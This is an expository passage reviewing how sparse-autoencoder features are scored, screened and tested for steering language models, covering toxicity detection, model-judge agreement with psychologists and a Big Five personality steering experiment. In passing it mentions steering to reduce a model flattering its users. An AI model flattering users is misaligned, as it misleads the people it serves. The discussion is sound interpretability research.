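According to *Qwen-Scope*, contrastive methods usually select features for steering by the difference in mean activation between the positive and negative texts. This measure favours features with large activations, even if they fire rarely. Suppose one feature fires with an activation of 40 on 5% of the positive texts and never on the negative ones, while another fires with an activation of only 1.5, but on 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones. The first has a mean difference of 2.0 and the second 1.2,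 although the second is clearly the better sign of the behaviour. The difference in how often they fire is 0.05 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

Cohen's d, the main score in Ma and colleagues' study, corrects for this by dividing by the typical spread of the activations within each set:

d = (average of a⁺ − average of a⁻) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spreads of the two sets into one. In the example, the rare feature gets a d of 0.3 and the frequent one a d of 2.7. Because the units cancel, d can also be compared between features whose activations have different scales. The frequency difference misses the enthusiasm feature because it fires on every text, but d would detect it because it fires more strongly on one set.

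Ma and colleagues also tried two other scores:

ROC-AUC = probability that a random a⁺ is larger than a random a⁻

frequency ratio = (p + 0.01) / (q + 0.01)

ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the activations, so one enormous value can't dominate it. It is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. Computing it exactly requires storing and sorting every text's activation, while the frequency difference needs only running counts. Sparse features are zero on many texts in both sets, and such ties usually count as half. The frequency ratio favours features that rarely fire on the negative texts, and the added 0.01 keeps it finite when a feature never fires on them.

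Cho and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between a feature's activation and the outcome of a task:

r = cov(a, y) / √(var(a) × var(y))

Here y is a score for the model's answer, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The model answers many questions, and features that were more active during good answers get a high r. Nobody has to write contrast pairs, because the contrast is between the model's own good and bad answers. This method also measures features while the model is producing the behaviour, whereas the Big Five search measures them while the model reads sentences that another model wrote. But the good and bad answers are not matched for subject. If the hard questions are mostly in one field, a feature for an easier field would correlate with success.

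*Steering LLMs?* uses a variant of the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are on positive texts) with recall (the share of positive texts on which the feature fires). In terms of true positives TP, false positives FP and false negatives FN,

calibrated F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + c × FP + FN)

The ordinary F1 score sets c to 1. Its value then depends on how common the label is, which makes it unreliable for comparing a popular topic with a rare one. The calibrated version chooses c so that the score comes out as if every label had the same prevalence π₀:

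c = (1 − π₀) π / (π₀ (1 − π))

where π is the label's actual prevalence in the data. *Steering LLMs?* sets π₀ to 0.001, which makes false positives extremely expensive. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, each one counts 999 times. The reasoning has to do with how people tag posts. Someone who mentions Europe in a question about doctoral applications may not tag it "Europe", so a feature for Europe will seem to misfire. A heavy penalty pushes the procedure towards high cut-offs, at which only posts that dwell on the topic count. *Steering LLMs?* also ignores labels with fewer than 50 examples, because the score varies wildly when there are few positives.

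The next table compares three features on the scores that can be calculated from firing counts alone. The first two are the conscientiousness and openness features from the reworded texts. The third is a hypothetical feature that fires on 95 high-pole texts and no low-pole texts, which gives it the same frequency difference as the openness feature. Each text counts as 1 if the feature fired on it and 0 if it didn't, so some of the values would change with real activations.

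| Score | Conscientiousness (349 and 20) | Openness (208 and 113) | Imaginary (95 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency difference | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Information (bits) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Cohen's d | 1.86 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Frequency ratio | 14.2 | 1.8 | 20.0 |
| Calibrated F1 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.32 |

The conscientiousness feature beats the openness feature on every score. The rare but exclusive feature ties with the openness feature on frequency difference and ROC-AUC, does somewhat better than it on the next three scores, and beats even the conscientiousness feature on the last two. Zhang and colleagues' rule would exclude it, because its firing rate of 0.19 is just below the second threshold. How to treat it depends on the purpose. An exclusive feature is ideal for labelling features by topic, but for a disposition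 that should show across many situations, a feature that fires in only about a fifth of them looks more like one facet.

In practice, the choice of formula may matter less than the table suggests. Ma and colleagues ranked the features of one layer by Cohen's d, by ROC-AUC and by frequency ratio, and found that the three top-100 lists overlapped substantially, partly because features in every list had to meet the same minimum d and ROC-AUC. Most features in each list also responded to a few inserted words. No formula applied to the same activations can separate a behaviour from a word that always accompanies it.

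Cho and colleagues compared selection rules by steering Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. On a set of harmful requests, the unsteered model scored 46.6%, where a higher score means more refusals. Steering with features selected by correlation raised the score to 73.8%, and features selected by mutual information raised it to 65.4%. A rule based on Fisher information, which requires gradients, gave 45.9%. Results for the first two rules varied by about 9 and 14 points between repeated runs, so the difference between them is not convincing. On a test of social bias with ambiguous questions, mutual information did better than correlation, with 64.8% against 62.1%. The rival methods all improved when Cho and colleagues gave them activations from the model's own answers instead of the prompt, so where the features are measured may matter as much as the scoring rule.

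Morise questions whether a large difference is needed at all. He estimates how a small push along a feature's decoder direction would change the firing rates of all the features, and prefers pushes that move the whole pattern towards the target texts and away from the others, instead of ranking features by jᵢ. When he applied this to harmful and harmless answers, many of the features he selected fired about equally often on both. Of the ten most influential, four responded to plainly relevant text, such as the openings of refusals, while the other six tended to fire on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "Thank you for sharing". Steering with ten features chosen this way improved safety scores more than the other methods he tried. A frequency screen would probably have discarded some of them, so a feature missing from the candidate list may still influence the behaviour.

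### How many pairs are enough

With a million features to score, some could pass the threshold by luck. Take a feature that has nothing to do with the trait and fires on half of all texts, which is the rate at which chance differences are largest. If the two sets contain *n* independent texts each, its frequency difference has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 500 texts per side, the standard error is 0.032, so the threshold of 0.16 is about five standard errors from zero. The probability of a difference that large in either direction arising by chance is about 4 in 10 million. Even if all 1.05 million features fired at this worst-case rate, we would expect fewer than one to pass by chance. Chance passes are even less likely in real dictionaries because most features fire on far fewer texts.

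Smaller sets produce many more false candidates at the same threshold. With 200 texts per side, 0.16 is 3.2 standard errors, and about 0.14% of such features would pass, or around 1,400 in a million. With 100 per side, it is 2.3 standard errors, and about 2% would pass, which could mean 20,000 false candidates. A researcher with little data can compensate by raising the threshold. The number of texts needed falls with the square of the threshold, so a threshold of 0.32 with 125 texts per side gives the same protection as 0.16 with 500. Finding the openness feature requires the larger set, but the conscientiousness feature would stand out clearly even with 50 texts per side.

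Pairing can change these figures, because only pairs in which the feature fires on exactly one text contribute noise. For an irrelevant feature, the standard error is the square root of the number of those pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. If the texts were independent and the feature fired on half of them, about 250 of 500 pairs would contribute noise, and the standard error would still be 0.032. If shared opening clauses reduce that number to 100, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the threshold is eight standard errors away.

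Repetition within the data, by contrast, could make the effective size of the openness set well below its 500 pairs. Only 19 categories of situation suited openness even before the experts reviewed them, so the set contains on average at least 26 pairs from each category. If the language model that wrote the pairs reused one idea throughout a category, such as making every conventional narrator in a museum look for the café, those pairs would provide little more information than a single pair.

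A simple way to allow for the first of these effects is to shuffle the labels. The researcher swaps the "high" and "low" labels at random within each pair, recounts, and sees how many features pass when there is no real contrast. To allow for the second, the researcher can randomly swap the labels for all the pairs in a category together. Cho and colleagues ran one control with shuffled labels and another with randomly chosen features, and concluded from them that their improvements came from how they selected features and not from steering as such.

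None of this protects against confounding, where a feature passes because of something else that differs between the poles. If the word "but" appears in 40% of the low-pole texts and 10% of the high-pole texts, a feature for it will have a frequency difference of about 0.3 however many pairs there are. With sets of this size, confounding is a more serious danger than luck. Even the openness feature, the weakest of the five, lies more than six standard errors from zero on the reworded texts, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

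### Toxicity in thirteen languages

The largest test of this score comes from *Qwen-Scope*, where the Qwen Team used it to detect toxic text. They worked with two models, of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, whose SAEs have about 32,000 and 64,000 features per layer. Besides the 4,000 texts per language that they searched with, they kept another 500 toxic and 500 clean ones for testing. Their score is the same frequency difference without the absolute value:

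Δᵢ = (share of toxic texts on which feature *i* fires) − (share of clean texts on which it fires)

Keeping the sign restricts the search to features that signal toxicity. They ranked the features in each layer and took the top 1, 2, 5 or 10, rather than setting a threshold.

These features then served as the classifier, with no further training. A test text counted as toxic if any of them fired on any of its tokens. In English, the best layer of each model reached an F1 score above 0.90 on the held-out texts. Half of the texts are toxic, so calling every text toxic would score 0.67. A single feature would reach 0.90 if it fired on 90% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones. That is a frequency difference of 0.8, higher than that of any of the five personality features on the reworded texts.

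Using more than a very small number of features brought little benefit. This may be because, under the rule, each added feature can catch more toxic texts but also adds its own false alarms. If ten features each fired independently on a random 3% of clean texts, together they would flag about 26% of them.

The best layers for English were in the middle-to-late part of both models. Finding them by testing every layer on the held-out texts is slow, and it slightly overstates the result because the best of several dozen scores is partly due to luck. The Qwen Team therefore looked for a way to choose the layer in advance. For each layer, they took the largest frequency difference that any feature achieved during the search, then picked the layer with the highest value. In the four languages for which they plotted the results (English, Russian, French and Chinese), that layer was usually the best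 or close to it. This suggests that a researcher short of time could start a search like Zhang and colleagues' with the layers that contain the strongest candidates.

When no single layer separated the texts well, they combined the best feature from each of the highest-ranked layers, again flagging a text if any of these features fired. This helped most in the languages where a single layer had done worst.

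To check how far the search depends on language, they also compared the ten top-ranked toxicity features for every pair of languages. The lists overlapped most between related languages, especially European ones, and in the middle layers. This fits how the English features performed in other languages, where they worked unevenly, though better and more consistently in the larger model. The personality features have not been tested in a comparable way.

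The small size of chance differences helps explain why the Qwen Team got almost the same results with a tenth of the discovery texts as with the full set. With 200 texts per side, a chance difference rarely exceeds 0.2, so a feature with a difference of 0.8 will still reach the top of the ranking. But 200 texts may not be enough for openness, where the chosen feature's difference was only 0.19.

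## Testing whether a candidate changes the output

A large frequency difference doesn't guarantee that a feature will change what the model writes, as three candidates printed by Zhang and colleagues show:

| Candidate | Trait | High-pole texts | Low-pole texts | Frequency difference | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, no. 7508 | Conscientiousness | 88.4% | 9.6% | 0.79 | Almost none |
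| Layer 14, no. 29594 | Extraversion | 93.4% | 25.8% | 0.68 | Clear change of tone |
| Layer 9, no. 17799 | Openness | 97.6% | 18.2% | 0.79 | Slight |

All three candidates pass the screen easily, and the one with the smallest frequency difference has the largest effect. The conscientiousness candidate also has an average activation about 14 times higher on conscientious texts than on the others. But at every strength from −5 to 5, the model's answer to a question about how it would behave in a complex situation was that it would stay calm and focused. The unsteered answer was already conscientious, which leaves little room for an increase but doesn't explain why subtracting the feature failed to produce a careless answer.

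The extraversion candidate changed the output as hoped. At −5 the model's answer described being kind and respectful, at 0 it mentioned enthusiasm, and at 5 it included "full of energy and enthusiasm" and ended with an exclamation mark. With the openness candidate, the answer changed from attending exhibitions to being immersed in the beauty of art, and most of that change came from subtracting the feature. These are single printed answers, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it. Still, for conscientiousness and openness, Zhang and colleagues eventually used other features, whose frequency differences on the reworded texts were only 0.66 and 0.19.

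### Why a feature can detect a behaviour without producing it

Steering with a feature changes the output only if later layers respond to its decoder direction. SAE training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards reconstructing a direction equally whether or not that direction affects the next word.

Later layers may also use the direction for something else. To predict the rest of a story with a diligent narrator, a model has to track what kind of person the narrator is. A feature that records this would fire on nearly every conscientious text, but turning it up might not change how the model describes its own conduct.

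Depth also matters, because after layer 23 of a 32-layer model, only eight layers remain to turn a change in the residual stream into a change in behaviour. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope SAEs. Judging from selected examples rather than a systematic count, they found that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to cause chaotic output in the early ones and had little influence in the late ones. Zhang and colleagues do not test which of these explanations applies to feature 7508.

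### The intervention test

The remedy is to steer with every candidate and read the results. Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a candidate and the six open questions for its trait.
2. Have the model answer each question while steering with the feature at several strengths (steering coefficients) between −5 and 5.
3. Show the answers, each marked with its strength, to a language model that acts as judge, along with a description of the trait and its two poles.
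4. Keep the feature if the answers are coherent and change clearly from one pole to the other.

The judge, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, returns 1 or 0 and is instructed to return 0 if unsure. The stated aim is to keep only features whose effect is monotonic, meaning the answers move steadily in one direction as the strength rises. But the judge's printed instructions require only a clear change of polarity, which is a little weaker.

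This step takes much more compute than the search. Testing one candidate at the five strengths in the printed cases takes 24 steered answers, so testing 700 candidates takes about 17,000. Testing all of the million or so features this way would take around 25 million, so the statistical screen has to come first.

Two details make the test easier to pass than it needs to be. First, the judge accepts a feature whether adding it increases or decreases the trait. If a feature fires mainly on extraverted texts, adding it should make the model more extraverted, so accepting the opposite effect too gives an irrelevant direction two ways to pass. Second, the judge sees the strengths in order, so it may find a trend in answers that differ only by chance. A stricter version would shuffle the answers, hide the strengths, have the judge rate each answer for the trait, and then check whether the ratings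 rise with the strength.

In *Many Are My Names*, a study of how a model represents its assistant persona and the characters it plays, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided testing a feature by switching it off to see whether the behaviour disappeared. They reasoned that an SAE often splits one concept across several features, and that the model can recover the same information from other tokens, so removing one feature leaves substitutes in place. In a preliminary check, switching off a single feature rarely changed a behaviour that they knew it was tied to. Adding a direction avoids this problem. However, a successful steering test shows only that the direction can produce the behaviour, which is enough to control it but doesn't explain how the model normally produces it, since that may happen by other means.

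### How well a model judge agrees with psychologists

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge on 723 candidates. Three psychologists reviewed the same candidates independently, gave each a yes or no, and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The judge kept 286 features and the psychologists kept 138, of which 103 were on both lists. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

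| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Judge rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

If we take the psychologists' consensus as correct, three figures matter most:

share of candidates that were valid = 138 / 723 = 19%

share of valid features that the judge found = 103 / 138 = 75%

share of the judge's acceptances that were right = 103 / 286 = 36%

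The first figure, 19%, is the best available estimate of how often a feature that passes the screen also controls the behaviour. The screen is still worth running, since picking features at random out of a million would be expected to succeed far less often. But a researcher who skipped the steering test would usually choose a feature that doesn't control the behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues report only the second figure, which makes the judge look better than the third does. The judge was instructed to be conservative, but nearly two thirds of the features it accepted were wrong. It agreed with the psychologists on 505 of the 723 candidates (70%), whereas rejecting every candidate would have matched their decisions on 81%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.31 between the judge and the psychologists' consensus. Before discussion, the psychologists' agreement with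 each other averaged 0.74 on the similar scale of Fleiss' kappa, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness.

The judge is still useful for sorting, since a candidate it accepts has a 36% chance of being valid, compared with 8% for one it rejects. Zhang and colleagues therefore adopted a mixed procedure, in which one psychologist audits the judge's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three, who decide them in the same way as in the study. If the first psychologist looked only at the features the judge had accepted, they would have 286 to read instead of 723, but would miss 35 valid ones. That is sensible for someone who needs one good feature per trait, but not for someone trying to list every feature involved in a trait.

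Model judges can do much better on a narrower task. Danilov and colleagues had one describe the effect of steering with a feature and mark which individual answers showed that effect. In a comparison on 191 answers, a person agreed with 90% of the judge's marks, and the judge found 98% of the answers that the person marked. But the person was checking for an effect that the judge had already described. Deciding whether a set of answers shows a change in conscientiousness is harder, and even the psychologists did not always agree on it.

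### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes a quick test for predicting which candidates will steer well before a researcher generates thousands of answers. The test distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly affect the words it produces, and gives each feature a score for both roles.

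Both scores start from the logit lens. A language model's last step is to multiply its final vector by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. The logit lens applies this step to a feature's decoder direction instead of the final vector, and Arad and colleagues keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These tokens are a guess at what the feature promotes.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each where it fires hardest. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list:

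input score = (peak tokens that are on the list) / (all peak tokens)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature, adding ten times the largest activation of any feature on that text. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next word. With *p* as its probability, *r* as its rank and *V* as the size of the vocabulary,

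P = (1 − r / V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any highly ranked token, so in practice the output score is close to the probability that the model's next token will be the highest-ranked one from the list. Computing the score takes one pass through the model and no examples of the concept.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B that fires on "primary" is a pure input feature, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model complete "She saw a" as a fluent sentence about a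 girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in total. Few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in roughly the last third, and both were low in between. Steering with features that scored high on both tended to have odd effects. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses", a word that often follows "contact", instead of about contact itself.

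To see whether the output score helps in practice, they used AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge rates steered answers from 0 to 2 for including a concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, then combines the three ratings. They tested 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature in two layers of Gemma-2 9B, and averaged the results for features above various output scores:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
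|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but this compares their best results with the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench reported for SAEs. Against their own unfiltered run, the gain is 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31. Each concept has only one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the average. The results therefore show that the output score identifies features that steer well, but not that every concept has such a feature. This matters to a user who wants conscientiousness and cannot swap it for an easier concept. The score is most useful when a search has produced many candidates for the same behaviour, as Zhang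 and colleagues' search does.

### When the output score adds little

*Steering LLMs?* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It matches features to topic labels by calibrated F1 score, drops those with an output score below 0.001, and steers with the 50 best matches. Leaving out the output score made the steering only modestly worse. Without it, the features were chosen almost entirely for when they fire, yet they still changed the output in the expected way, which the paper calls somewhat surprising.

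The choice of threshold explains part of the conflict. At a threshold of 0.001, Arad and colleagues also found only a modest gain, from 0.387 to 0.415 in layer 31 and from 0.293 to 0.373 in layer 20. Their large improvement in layer 20 came from a much stricter threshold of 0.1.

Label quality probably explains some of the rest. AxBench's features are labelled automatically, and a feature with a wrong label fails the benchmark even if it steers strongly towards something else, so many of the failures may be labelling errors. Features that closely match the tags people gave their own posts are less likely to be mislabelled, so there are fewer errors for the output score to filter out. Consistent with this, the selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even when both groups kept their original automatic labels and the output score was not used.

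A good match on the input side may not be enough for the Big Five traits. *Steering LLMs?* steers towards topics such as baseball, where writing about the subject and including the concept are nearly the same thing. It keeps the top 50 matches, while Zhang and colleagues keep everything above a lenient threshold, and only 19% of their candidates passed. However, feature 7508 would have met a far stricter threshold and still failed. *Steering LLMs?* also reports poor results from steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama Scope, the SAE family that Zhang and colleagues used on a related model.

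The output score is also a weak test for dispositions because it favours features that promote particular tokens, and no list of 20 tokens amounts to conscientiousness. The five features that Zhang and colleagues chose come from layers 6 to 13 of Llama's 32. Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero in the first half of Gemma, so if Llama is similar, a filter on the output score would probably have removed most of the five. A feature in an early or middle layer can still influence behaviour through many later steps without immediately making any single word likely. For a high-order behaviour, generating full answers is therefore the better test, though slower, because it measures the behaviour itself.

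### Whether interpretable features steer better

Researchers who label features automatically hope that a feature with a clear description will also be good for steering the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench ratings.

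They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning no relationship. Tau was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 for those with around 50 active features per token, and absent in those with several hundred. Llama Scope is at the sparse end of this range.

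These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the features with better descriptions within one SAE also control the output better, which a researcher choosing from a list of candidates needs to know.

Wang and colleagues also proposed another quick filter. They amplify a feature, look at the *k* most likely next tokens, and compute

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

before and after. They prefer features that change C the most in either direction, which are those that make the model much more or much less certain of its next word. On the three models, average steering scores were 0.13 to 0.17 with no selection, 0.23 to 0.29 with the output score, and 0.29 to 0.40 with this measure. It doesn't depend on a list of tokens, so it might suit dispositions better, but it registers only the size of an effect and not its content.

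After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and improvement in steering was −0.07, effectively zero. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant among the features that steer best. Their conclusion goes further than the measurement, which correlates interpretability with the percentage gain from selection. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve, so it could have a small gain but a high final score. It is safer to conclude that a clear description is weak evidence that a feature is useful for control, and that this has to be tested by steering.

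### The controls a sound test needs

Almost any large enough push will change what a model writes. Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma-3 4B with 50 random directions in each of three layers, scaled to match the peak activations of real features. They then applied the same check they used for features, in which a judge looked for any consistent effect across 72 answers to 12 prompts. In the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed.

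Real features and random directions differed in the kind of effect they had. Of the random directions that passed, between 69% and 85% had effects too vague or inconsistent to classify, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. None of these random directions made a character start behaving like an AI assistant, as a few of the real features did. A specific change predicted in advance is therefore much stronger evidence than a visible change alone, which proves very little. Zhang and colleagues do predict the change, so random directions would surely pass their test less often. But about 7 of the 150 random directions produced a recognisable tone, and a judge looking for neuroticism might well accept one of those tones, "melancholic".

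An SAE's feature directions follow patterns that occur in the model's activity, and random directions usually don't, so steering with real but unrelated features is a useful second control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used both controls in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* and found that random directions also did damage. At one large strength, a feature for philosophical language cut the variety of the model's vocabulary to 65% of its normal level, and so did random directions of the same size. Without the random control, someone might have blamed the feature for damage that any steering vector of that size would cause.

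They also show why a test should cover several steering strengths. One feature in a small Qwen model fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The unsteered model made such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature should have raised the rate, but at a coefficient of 500 it fell to 34%, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Subtracting the feature at 1,000 cut the rate to 3%, so someone who tried only that setting would have concluded that the feature simply controls disclaimers. These coefficients multiply a direction of length one in a stream whose vectors have a length of about 1,600, so they aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' scale.

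Coherence also needs a proper measurement. At a coefficient of 500, a standard check for very short answers and endlessly repeated words flagged none of the output. Yet only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen repeated the test on eight questions they had not used to find the features, and found the same pattern.

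The Big Five study covers some of these controls:

| Control | What it guards against | In the Big Five study |
|---|---|---|
| Several strengths | Effects that reverse or break down | Yes, from −5 to 5 |
| Coherence check | Mistaking damage for a change of behaviour | Yes, by the judge and psychologists |
| Held-out questions | Effects tied to the texts used in the search | Partly |
| Random directions of equal size | Effects that any push would cause | Not reported |
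| Unrelated features | Effects that any real feature would cause | Not reported |

The open questions are only partly held out, because they cover the same categories of situation as the pairs and Zhang and colleagues also used them to select the features. A feature that passed partly by luck on six questions will look better on those six than on new ones. The personality questionnaire they gave the steered models afterwards is a fairer test in this respect.

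The test also left out higher steering strengths. Zhang and colleagues followed Anthropic in using coefficients of up to 5, a range in which steering had left Claude's scores on a general knowledge test mostly intact. Ronge and colleagues point out that this finding shows only that the model still works, and that scores might hold up because steering in that range does little. In their pilot on cultural values, Zhang and colleagues reported answers at −20 and 20. Some of the rejected personality candidates might have shown an effect at that strength, though the answers might also have been less fluent.

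The missing controls matter more, because they would show how many of the 138 accepted features probably passed by chance. The 585 rejected candidates are a partial substitute, since they are real features that were steered over the same range of coefficients and did not change the trait. Of all the candidates, 19% passed, which suggests that irrelevant features would pass less often than that, but not how much less. If irrelevant features passed 5% of the time, about 36 of the 723 candidates would have passed by chance, or roughly a quarter of those accepted. Mixing 100 random directions and unrelated features into the pool without labels would have shown how often the judge and the psychologists accept a direction unrelated to the trait. This would have required 14% more steering.

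## The Big Five experiment

The intervention test used six questions per trait and a judge that was told which change to look for. To measure the effect on a larger scale, Zhang and colleagues took one feature for each Big Five trait, steered the model with it, and gave the model a long personality questionnaire. They repeated this with CAA and with a personality prompt. They also gave the steered model a test of social skills, to see whether changing a trait also changes abilities as human psychology would predict.

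### The model and the questionnaire

The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B further on reasoning written by its much larger model R1. The psychologists accepted 138 candidate features, and Zhang and colleagues chose one of these to represent each trait. The results therefore describe only five features, which may work better than a typical accepted one.

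The experiment compared four conditions. The first was the model without steering. The second steered with the SAE feature at strengths of 5 and −5. The third applied a CAA vector in the same layer at strengths of 2 and −2. The fourth was P² (Personality Prompting), which describes the wanted personality in the prompt instead of editing the activations.

The questionnaire, TRAIT, comes from Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They started with 71 statements from two human questionnaires, such as "I'm outgoing and sociable." GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then wrote five scenarios for each using a database of everyday situations. The resulting 8,000 questions cover the Big Five plus narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. In one extraversion question, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting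 friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answers suit a person who scores high on the trait, and two suit a low scorer. Two psychology professionals judged a sample of 200 items and correctly identified whether an answer was high or low on the trait 97.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues report two numbers for each condition:

trait score = high-trait answers / valid answers

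valid rate = valid answers / all questions

An answer is invalid if the model ignores the instructions or produces nonsense. The printed fractions fit 1,000 questions per trait.

Individual answers to such questions are unstable. Lee and colleagues found that models changed about a third of their Big Five answers when the options appeared in a different order, and about a quarter when the question was reworded. Random changes mostly average out over 1,000 questions, but a consistent preference for the first option would still bias the results, so they present the options in two orders and average the results.

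### The scores

In each pair of scores below, the first is for steering or prompting towards the high pole, and the second is for the low pole.

| Trait | No steering | SAE feature | CAA | P² prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | 0.785 / 0.628 | 0.807 / 0.422 | 0.758 / 0.610 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | 0.904 / 0.829 | 0.715 / 0.763 | 0.861 / 0.822 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 / 0.397 | 0.295 / 0.143 | 0.572 / 0.215 |
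| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 / 0.102 | 0.929 / 0.127 | 0.221 / 0.126 |
| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 / 0.516 | 0.614 / 0.352 | 0.616 / 0.403 |

The valid rates, in the same order, are:

| Trait | No steering | SAE feature | CAA | P² prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 96.0% | 94.2% / 99.4% | 99.3% / 98.7% | 98.9% / 96.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 95.8% | 96.1% / 98.5% | 93.0% / 80.0% | 98.5% / 97.6% |
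| Extraversion | 97.7% | 98.5% / 97.2% | 92.4% / 86.2% | 98.7% / 98.3% |
| Neuroticism | 95.9% | 96.1% / 94.4% | 14.1% / 28.3% | 96.9% / 98.3% |
| Openness | 95.9% | 95.1% / 94.7% | 93.8% / 97.1% | 96.9% / 99.0% |

Zhang and colleagues claim that SAE steering is more stable than CAA and performs better. The stability claim holds at the strengths they used. The valid rate with SAE steering never fell below 94%, and every trait's score rose with one sign and fell with the other. The performance claim holds for only some traits.

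The SAE feature succeeded most clearly on neuroticism. Steering with it more than doubled the score in one direction and halved it in the other, with almost no loss of valid answers. CAA badly degraded the model's output. In the printed example, the question is whether to send someone a text message to clarify things and apologise, and the model repeats "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" more than 20 times. The CAA score of 0.929 is based on only 141 usable answers, which may not be representative.

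The feature raised the extraversion score the most, by 0.21, compared with 0.13 for the prompt. CAA lowered the score with either sign, so it could make the model more introverted but not more extraverted. The prompt was much better than the feature at producing introversion, with a score of 0.215 compared with 0.397.

Conscientiousness changed less, partly because the unsteered model already chose the conscientious answer 87% of the time. Steering with the feature raised this to 90% or lowered it to 83%, depending on the sign. If we treat the questions as independent, each change is about two and a half standard errors, so both are probably real. CAA lowered the score with either sign, and lowered it more with the sign that was meant to raise it. The feature controls this trait better than CAA does, but it doesn't make the model careless.

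CAA controls agreeableness better than the SAE feature does. The difference between its high and low scores is 0.385, compared with 0.157 for the feature, and at least 98% of its answers were valid in both directions. Almost all of the advantage is at the low end, so the SAE feature is the weaker choice for making a model less agreeable, for example to stop it flattering its users.

For openness, the feature's two settings differ by only 0.027, with a standard error of about 0.023, so these scores don't show that the feature has any effect. Comparing the answers question by question might reveal a small one, since the model answered the same questions each time. CAA and the prompt each moved the score by more than 0.2 between their two settings, again with mostly valid answers. We might have expected a weak result from the feature, because it was also the worst at separating the opposite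 texts.

Averaged over the five traits, the difference between the high and low settings is 0.17 for both the features and the P² prompt. The features do better on neuroticism and P² does better on openness. P² may be a weak baseline. When Lee and colleagues prompted four other models to be highly neurotic, using three prompting methods, the models chose the neurotic answer about 72% of the time on average. With P², the model here chose it only 22% of the time. Either this model responds weakly to such prompts or a better prompt would have a larger effect.

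### What tuning could change

Zhang and colleagues ran CAA at a fixed strength of ±2 for every trait, a value they took from earlier work on a different model, Llama 2. For the SAE features, they used ±5 and cite ablation experiments in support of it. They also applied CAA in the layer where they had found their chosen SAE feature. Three of the five features come from the first third of the layers, before the point where CAA's inventors found that behaviours begin to separate. A fair comparison would let each method use its best layer, try several strengths, and plot the trait score against the valid rate.

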